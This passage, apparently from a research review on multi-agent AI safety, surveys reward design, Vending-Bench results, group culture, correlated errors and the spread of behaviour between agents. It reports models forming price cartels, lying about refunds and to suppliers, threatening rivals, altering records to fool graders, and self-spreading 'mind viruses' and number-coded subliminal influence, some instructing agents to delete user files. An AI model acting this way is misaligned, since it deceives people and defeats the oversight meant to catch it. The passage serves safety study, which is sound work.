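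Under the first explanation, developers could reduce the problem by changing how they teach collaboration, but under the second it would remain as long as shortcuts earned rewards. Anderson (2026) also regards the first as less worrying in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and Anderson suggests that comparing the two companies' training would help to show where the behaviour comes from.

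The evidence here only partly supports Ngo's final step, in which agents learn to hide their motives. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automated graders. But they wrote openly about doing so in their chains of thought, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI plans to change several stages of training. It is adding more examples of safe conduct to pretraining, which fits Ngo's hope that early lessons go deeper. During reinforcement learning, additional reward models (programs that score behaviour) will penalise unsafe actions across more tasks. Training with other agents will teach models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. OpenAI will also set thresholds for stepping in during a training run, so that it can address serious misbehaviour before the run ends.

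Anderson doubts that more graders alone can solve such problems. If bad behaviour still brings a high reward, training pushes models to do it more subtly, or even to collude in hiding it from the grader. OpenAI's plan to reduce the flaws that reward cheating is therefore at least as important as its plan to catch more cheating.

### Three ways to reward a group

OpenAI's subagent training is an example of what Anderson calls fully cooperative training, in which all agents work towards one result. Its main hazard is deference, since an agent that has learned to do whatever the group needs may drop its own task when other agents suggest a different one. Limits on time and text also reward brief messages, which may become hard for people to read.

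Developers might instead reward each agent according to how much it contributed. This would discourage idleness if they could measure contributions accurately. If they can't, agents gain by claiming credit for others' work, or by doing little and sharing in the result. Anderson gives the example of research agents that can see one another's code. If only the best contribution earns a reward, an agent has reason to make its work hard to follow so that the others can't build on it. Anderson offers no observed case of this, but people in competitive workplaces do similar things.

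Competitive training most closely resembles Ngo's virtual world. An agent succeeds by outperforming others or by competing with them to make money in a market. Agents are likely to learn to exploit rivals and gain power over them. They also need to resist exploitation, and Anderson worries that this could make them hold on to their current goals and become less corrigible.

Each kind of training thus tends to fix one fault but risks causing another. For example, an agent that ignores its peers is harder to recruit into a conspiracy but also works less well with them. The best evidence on competitive training comes from a simulated business.

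### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. Each model gets a vending machine and $500 to start with, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest product, so the models face the same dilemma as neighbouring petrol stations, where each can win customers by undercutting the others but all earn less if they all cut prices.

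Three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Anthropic traced some of this behaviour to training focused on business skills and robustness against hostile agents, which had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.7. The company removed that training for Opus 4.8.

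Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model was much worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high. In the single-player test, it finished with $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

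The removed training doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap was much smaller at a lower reasoning setting, where Opus 4.8 made $5,787 and Opus 4.7 made $7,971. Andon Labs suspects that very long reasoning filled the new model's working memory, so it had to summarise more often and forgot more as a result. The two models also differ in more than this one part of their training, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The result is still a warning for OpenAI, whose plan to make agents resist manipulation resembles part of the training Anthropic removed.

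Andon Labs saw Opus 4.8 fix prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case it made a deal with competitors and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened another agent with a price war for undercutting the agreed price. Anderson, however, writes that the bad behaviours disappeared in Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no clear instances of them, but it was describing the single-player test, which has no rival sellers to collude with.

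When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, it usually seemed to be trying to avoid punishment. For example, its reasoning described price-fixing as risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons. Opus 4.8's behaviour is close to what Ngo's readers objected to, since an agent that behaves well only to avoid a penalty may stop when it expects none. Opus 4.8 also often identified its setting as a simulation, so it may behave differently in a real business.

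Later models don't show a steady improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but was an unreliable partner in them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 once recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards similar deals.

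In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four Arena games without collusion. Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time. The balances below come from the single-player test, and the conduct described comes from both that test and Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels, lied about refunds |
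| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Fixed prices less often, no deception found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels in every Arena game, invented rival quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused to collude, lied to suppliers |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude, lied to suppliers |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

A model doesn't have to choose between honesty and profit. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in the table and told no lies, although among the Claude models the most honest one earned the least. Training that stops agents from colluding with their rivals doesn't necessarily make them honest with everyone else. Opus 5.5 earned about three times as much as Opus 4.8 without joining a cartel, but it told one supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when the current supplier charged $1.35 and had refused to go lower.

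## Culture and collective ability: how far the comparison with human groups holds

Training determines what an AI agent can do alone. In humans, however, individual ability is a poor guide to what a group can achieve. Someone who studied a single human brain but knew nothing about writing, schools or trade would have little reason to predict vaccines or Moon landings. If the same is true of AI agents, tests of single models will miss much of what groups of them can do.

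### Cumulative culture

The usual explanation for human success is cumulative culture, in which people learn what earlier generations knew, improve it a little and pass it on. Tennie, Call and Tomasello called this "cultural ratcheting". *Eureka!* explains that inventors start from their predecessors' designs, correct flaws and improve efficiency. According to *Small steps for mankind*, the anthropologist Henrich credits this process rather than individual intelligence for humanity's unusual abilities.

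Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a society as a "collective brain". On this view, an invention doesn't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three influences on innovation: how connected people are, how accurately they learn from one another, and how much their ideas vary.

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) traced the process through 14 years of competitions in which entrants could build on one another's code. Successful small changes to the leading entry outnumbered successful big leaps by 16 to 1. Each entry borrowed from only a few others, but repeated copying combined ideas from many people. Variety fell over time because entrants were all refining the same few solutions.

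### A collective as one AGI

Ngo applied this idea to AI in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He pointed out that no single human was clever enough to take control of the world from chimpanzees, and that millions of humans did it together after culture had made them far more capable as a group. A group of cooperating AGIs could likewise be more capable than any of its members, and it may then be useful to think of the group as one AGI. This could happen even if developers train only one AGI, since they would have strong reasons to run many copies and let them share what they learn.

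Ngo compared a collective of AIs with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work, and found neither clearly safer. A collective's members have to exchange messages, which people might read or restrict. But the collective could reorganise itself, and it might be harder to retrain, because if one member starts to learn a new skill and gets in the others' way, the group's reward falls and that member learns to stop trying. Members with different goals may make the group less single-minded, or their rivalry may push it towards dangerous behaviour.

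One reader replied that restricting messages might not make them easier to understand, because agents would compress them until they looked like noise. The reader also doubted that a clear line separates one AI from many, and compared the question to deciding which icy bodies count as planets. Two copies of a program may be identical in every bit, share memories up to some moment, or have the same network but no memories in common. Networks with the same design but different training are less alike, and networks with different designs are less alike still.

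The reader suggested two possible tests for whether systems count as separate agents. The first is whether they have different final goals, so that each has to reckon with the other as a player in a game. The second is whether both would still pursue something if all communication between them were cut. The tests can give different results for current products. A root agent and its subagents share a goal, so they count as one system by the first test, but a subagent that could still work on its task after losing contact would count as a separate agent by the second. Ngo's main point holds despite this objection, because a group can have abilities that one copy lacks whether people call it one AI or many.

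### General ability from narrower agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed another way a group might become an AGI, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills. They call this "patchwork AGI".

Their example is a financial report. Agent A has agent B search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

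The argument is partly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. General ability could then build up gradually as agents join the network, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks. It might go unnoticed, because no developer would have built or tested an AGI. People could also be part of the network without knowing its purpose, for example by signing documents that an AI can't legally sign.

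The example is already out of date, since one current agent with a search tool and a way to run code can do all four jobs. The largest groups on record also look more like Ngo's collective than a patchwork. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, all ran on one general model. But the argument about cost still holds for routine work, as does the warning that nobody may be responsible for testing the whole network.

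### Conventions that nobody chose

Both hypotheses assume that agents can develop shared ways of working. The simplest case is a convention, such as a shared name for something. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether conventions form in groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a group.

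With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about round 15. The fourth and oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no measurable preference. The researchers traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 51% of the time on its first move and 56% by its third, because of how it reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, it returned to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, which made it more likely to succeed, and its advantage grew.

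The researchers then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it took to make the rest switch. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of the group is enough. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. It took fewer of these agents to overturn the letter that groups favoured less.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned from their training data how such experiments turn out. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is best. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues noted that the models assumed they were playing a single opponent.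 If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the group would never have agreed. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why a group of unbiased agents favours the letter M, or why a few stubborn agents can overturn a choice the group has settled on. The objection is stronger against treating the agents as stand-ins for people than it is for safety, where it matters less whether a group's habit is new or comes from training data.

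The size of a group can change what its agents settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how models choose in every possible state of memory and used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. Chance can decide the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where a slight bias in the agents' reactions determines the result. A group can also reverse its members' individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size above which the result was certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, so a test on a few dozen agents may not predict what thousands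 will do.

Agreement also depends on which agents can meet. Some large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that some of these groups did agree when each agent had a fixed set of neighbours, but not when the neighbours kept changing.

### Cooperation and records across generations

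Cooperation often requires a sacrifice that following a convention does not. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether agents could pass on generosity. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give away any amount, and the other received double. The giver could see how the receiver had recently treated someone else, but no two agents met twice, so agents could benefit from being generous only through their reputation. The six agents with the most units survived to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors.

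Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while GPT-4o groups became less so and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups changed little. But cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Small differences at the start may therefore determine the outcome, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold. When agents could also pay to reduce another's wealth, the Claude groups did somewhat better. The Gemini agents punished one another in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

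These models are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that new Claude agents may have been generous because Claude tends to write generous strategies, not because selection favoured generosity. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment with a neutral condition to separate the two effects. Its agents don't know the market's rules, so they can't plan around them.

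Other researchers have let agents store and share written text. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, removed the agents' memory between turns and gave groups of three a shared text store that constantly decayed. The agents worked out ways to manage the store and kept rewriting its contents, so their stories stayed coherent for longer than any piece of text lasted. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world had to gather energy and eventually died, but the texts they wrote remained. Later agents extended some of these texts into branching lineages, and groups divided up work and tried to govern themselves. Another AI system interpreted the records, so the more human-sounding descriptions depend partly on its judgement.

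A text helps later agents only if they use it. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich reports on the AI Village, where 27 agents from different companies work on shared projects for eight hours a day. They write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to relearn. They can search the Village's history but seldom use it. They have the materials for cumulative culture, but they often fail to build on what was learned before.

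### Whether groups achieve more

Muthukrishna has since helped test how well theories of human social learning apply to current AI models. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test each function at only eight points and then had to predict the function's values elsewhere. The agents had a message board, but nobody told them to use it or that they all had the same problems. Always guessing the average would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

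Three of 13 models gained substantially from the board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Five agents that pool their results can have up to 40 observations of a function instead of eight if they test different points. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their queries until the group had a plan. In a similar run, Astra agents compared results only after using most of their queries.

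Argon scored below Sol and Astra when the agents worked alone but above both when they could talk, so testing only single agents would have given the wrong ranking for groups. This result is the clearest evidence for Ngo's argument that individual ability is a poor guide to a group's.

The comparison with people held only in part. Theories of human social learning predict that people turn to others more when those others face similar problems and when learning alone is harder. The four communicating models tested for this all posted more, on average, when their tasks overlapped. But Sol and Astra posted most when they had eight or sixteen tests per function, even though they needed help most when they had four. The experiment also involved pooling rather than cumulative culture, because nothing carried over between runs.

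Anthropic tested groups on a more practical task in August 2026. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the group used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, used 6.5 million tokens to find 21 flaws, or about 310,000 per flaw.

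Much of the group's apparent threefold advantage in efficiency may have come from its freedom to look where flaws were easiest to find. About half of the flaws it found lay outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search, and inside those directories the cost per flaw was similar. Independent agents with the same freedom would have made a fairer comparison. Only 12 flaws were found by both, and the group missed nine that the independent agents found. The group's members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

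Software development is harder to share among agents than a search for flaws, because one agent's change can break another's, while an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace that no human could follow. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

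The models differed in how they handled shared code. Eighty agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

Older models could do worse in a pair than alone. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to add compatible features to the same program. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages reduced clashes in the code but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

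Whether extra agents help also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a game-planning task, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by up to 70%. The teams used part of their fixed computing budget for messages, which left less for the task itself.

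Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, since there was less left to gain. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists two other reasons from earlier research for diminishing returns: members of larger groups repeat one another's work and are too alike.

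A famous unsolved problem is far below the 45% mark, so it is a good candidate for a large group. But we can't tell from OpenAI's success how much the agents gained by talking. They produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to company figures quoted by Willison, and some of the benefit may have come from the amount of computing alone.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The widely shared facts favoured the wrong option, and the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Human groups make the same mistake, tending to discuss what everyone already knows.

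### Where the comparison breaks down

People need years to learn a trade, and their knowledge is lost when they die unless they teach it. An agent can be copied at any moment, along with everything in its working memory. Once one agent has worked out how a program fits together, a thousand copies can start from the same understanding. Copying could let AI groups build on earlier knowledge much faster than human groups do, although copies also inherit the original's mistakes.

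A group of copies of one model has less variety to draw on than a human group. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once in an early version of the game test, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". People in Miu's contests also converged on similar solutions, but they started from different backgrounds. Agents with different tasks and histories will vary more than Anthropic's did, and developers can mix models from several companies. Most of the experiments on culture and conventions used a single model per group, so they provide little evidence about mixed groups.

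Agents also differ from human groups in how much effort communication takes compared with the work itself. Human organisations hold long meetings before they act because agreeing on a plan usually takes less effort than doing the work twice. Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. An agent may therefore do better to repeat a small job than to explain it, and a group that talks very little may be efficient rather than dysfunctional. Human habits of teamwork, and the norms and courts that support them, may need changes to suit agents.

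People also change as they learn from their culture, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while its agents work. A group of agents stores what it learns in its messages and files, and agents that never read them don't benefit. Developers could train the next model on those records, which could pass one group's lessons on to every copy of that model.

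## How mistakes and bad behaviour spread across agents

Copies of a model share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake today. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 agents will make one, and more than 20 would be surprising. If the agents are identical and face the same situation, there is a 99% chance that none makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases, but a company that can repair 10 failures a day may not survive 1,000 at once. Tests of single agents don't reveal this risk, because each agent has a 1% chance of failing either way.

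Correlation also weakens safeguards that depend on a second opinion. If three agents vote and each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent, but 1% of the time when they always make the same errors. In the second case, the two extra agents don't make the vote any more reliable.

Many agents can also fail because a mistake passes from one to the next. Isolating agents from one another stops this spread, but it doesn't prevent a mistake that they would all have made anyway.

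### Agents that fail together

Much of the similarity Anthropic has seen between agents is harmless. For example, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of a game the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose a compiler or a program that draws scenes by tracing rays of light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have shared what they had learned.

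Similar behaviour does more harm when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. The agents' similarity may not be the only cause. As in the prisoner's dilemma, any single agent benefits from asking more often, so a more varied group might also have flooded the queue.

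A traffic game separates the harm caused by agents' similarity from the harm caused by their selfishness. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. Travel time rose from 20 to 100 minutes in proportion to the share of drivers on a road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents were told each morning which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of the agents chose the road that had been more crowded, and trips averaged 95 minutes.

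The warning backfired because it led nearly every agent to avoid the emptier road, which therefore stayed empty and was named again in the next day's tip. This lasted for all 100 rounds. Selfishness can't explain it, because an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes, probably because some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided the road it named.

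The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its average to 70–75 minutes, but GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its normal reasoning setting even without the warning. Giving agents different information helped. In groups of 20, trips took 95 minutes when every agent got the warning, 71 when all got the previous day's travel times instead, and 65 when five got the warning and the other 15 got the travel times.

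### How many independent opinions a group has

Most real groups fall somewhere between independent and identical. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the group is worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

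independent agents. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, that were betting on the answers to factual questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones. A thousand would also be worth 1.4, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Groups of 5 to 40 agents were no more accurate than one agent alone.

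Mixing models helped somewhat. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Some of the similarity seems to come from training models to give answers that raters prefer. In one model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Such figures can overstate the problem. Two models may agree often just because some questions are easy and others are hard, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. A stricter test is whether two models choose the same wrong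 answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applied that test to more than 350 models and found that correlated errors were widespread and more common among capable models.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

When agents communicate, bad behaviour can spread from one to another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this with the standard model of epidemics. The key quantity is how many other agents each affected agent passes the behaviour to. This equals the number of agents it reaches before it recovers or someone isolates it, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour.

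Suppose an agent with a mistake or bad behaviour reaches 10 others, and each has a 5% chance of adopting it. Each affected agent then affects half an agent on average, so an outbreak that starts with one agent averages 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two agents in total. If the chance of adoption is 15%, each affected agent affects 1.5 more on average, and the tenth round of transmission averages about 58 new cases. The outbreak may still die out by luck in the first few rounds, and it slows once most agents are affected. But tripling the chance of adoption can turn an outbreak that averages two agents into one that affects most of a large group.

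Making the first failure rarer doesn't change how many further failures each one causes. If an agent goes wrong on its own in one task out of 10,000, a group that does 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one such failure. When each failure causes more than one other, a single failure may be enough to start a spread through the group. Developers can also misjudge how many agents are in contact. For example, Wu and colleagues passed data between two supposedly separate test environments through a network that the software had set up by default.

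### Ideas that ask to be copied

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could spread ideas by persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that, once adopted, leads an agent to pass it on. To make one, they had a language model write and rewrite prompts and kept the versions that spread best.

In the first set-up, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one of them the virus and let it do nothing except send private messages. They counted another agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly promoted the idea. A devotion to whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to translate whale calls. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Both kinds of virus spread much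 less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the others.

The second set-up tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages, and then the software erased the conversation, leaving only their files. Whenever an agent restarted, it loaded one of its files as part of its standing instructions. Newly infected agents then met uninfected ones. Four of the viruses contained instructions for a specific action, ranging from writing a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files, and all four spread. Agents that had copied the virus into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. Those that had saved it elsewhere often overlooked it and passed it on in only 17%. At 55%, an outbreak grows if each infected agent meets two uninfected ones.

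Viruses that promoted a belief tended to change as they spread. One began as praise for American technology and ended as concern for the Linux systems that the agents ran on. The viruses that lasted usually included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless judged the risk real but limited, mainly because it was easy to reduce. Adding a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even to viruses developed to overcome the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the virus. Giving agents a task also reduced spread, mostly because they forgot to pass the message on. On a simulated social network, the same methods produced a successful virus only when it came with a malicious program that rewrote the agent's instructions. The researchers also found no sign of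 a very successful virus on Moltbook, a real social network for agents.

The danger could be greater than it was in these experiments. Most used two fairly weak models and agents with little else to do. More capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the four action viruses, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson suggests that the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really spread.

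### Bad behaviour that arrives as ordinary work

Warning agents about self-spreading ideas may not protect them from bad behaviour that contains no instruction to copy it. Wu and colleagues gave agents the record of a half-finished task in which another model was about to do something forbidden, and told them only to continue. Across four models, agents carried out the forbidden action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with at most one scenario on ordinary tasks. They were 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to do it when continuing a task than when a user asked for it directly. Agents that rarely start something bad may therefore readily continue it. The study doesn't show bad behaviour spreading from agent to agent, because the researchers wrote the half-finished tasks using a model altered to refuse less, and they didn't test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on.

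*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that models became more antisocial over repeated three-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and that repeating their original instructions to them often made this worse.

Agents outside the laboratory copy one another too. In June 2026, agents in an OpenAI test found that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to share answers. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, compared what each agent wrote with what it could see at the time. If a fifth of recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about a fifth of new agents put it in theirs.

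The analysis also separates copying from shared habits. For terms invented on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth round of a test, copying from the page explained about 91% of the choices. For style choices such as capitalization, it explained about 72%, and the model's own habits accounted for the rest. New terms are therefore the easiest to plant, and whoever writes first has the most influence. But usernames and capital letters are harmless, and these agents were already misusing the wiki, so the study doesn't show how easily a well-behaved agent picks up misconduct.

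Copying is useful if agents copy what works. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a search game in which language-model agents copied their neighbours more than people did. But the agents' copying was only weakly linked to their payoff, with a correlation of 0.25, compared with close to 0.9 for two standard search algorithms in the same game.

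### Influence that a filter cannot see

People can read the text of a mind virus, but Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied influence that leaves nothing suspicious in the messages. Language models make odd associations between numbers and ideas. For example, Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, associates the number 613 with lions. The researchers tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those most strongly associated with each of ten animals. They then arranged six agents in a chain, told the first to love one of these numbers and spread that love, and afterwards asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal by name.

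On average, the first agent named lions 20 times as often as it did when the conversation was about a random number. The second agent named them 6 times as often, and the sixth twice as often. By the sixth agent, the effect was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals. The bias therefore weakened as it spread, whereas the action viruses in the earlier experiment stayed nearly as strong from one agent to the next.

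The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less so. The average difference in accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy more, with the third agent scoring about 74% in both cases, compared with 79% for an agent that had no such conversation. Weckbecker and colleagues call the effect modest, and the subtitle of *Thought Virus*, which included "Viral Misalignment" in the earlier version, has "Spreading Subliminal Biases" instead in the conference version. The associations differ between models, so a group of different models should be harder to influence this way.

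### Why trusting less is no cure

Two of Anthropic's tests show why making agents more suspicious of one another isn't enough. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. The scouts were simple scripts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models trusted the reports too much and fell to 62%.

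The second was the test that divided the facts about a decision among four agents. Only groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly. Here the agents needed to listen more, because the member that knew the decisive fact either didn't mention it or gave up once the others seemed to agree.

In both tests, one source disagrees with the rest. That source is lying in the first test, but in the second it is the only one with the right evidence. An agent that learns to dismiss lone dissenters will do better with the scouts and worse in the group, and an agent that learns to believe them will do the reverse. The agent needs to judge when a source deserves trust. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so models can improve on one without getting worse on the other.

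People have safeguards beyond their own judgement. Anthropic notes that courts discount testimony from interested witnesses but protect a lone witness, and that people risk their reputation by lying. Agents usually have no reputation and no colleague who remembers them. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models didn't act on this unless something prompted them to. This may be why a short warning worked so well against mind viruses.

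### Sudden shared failures

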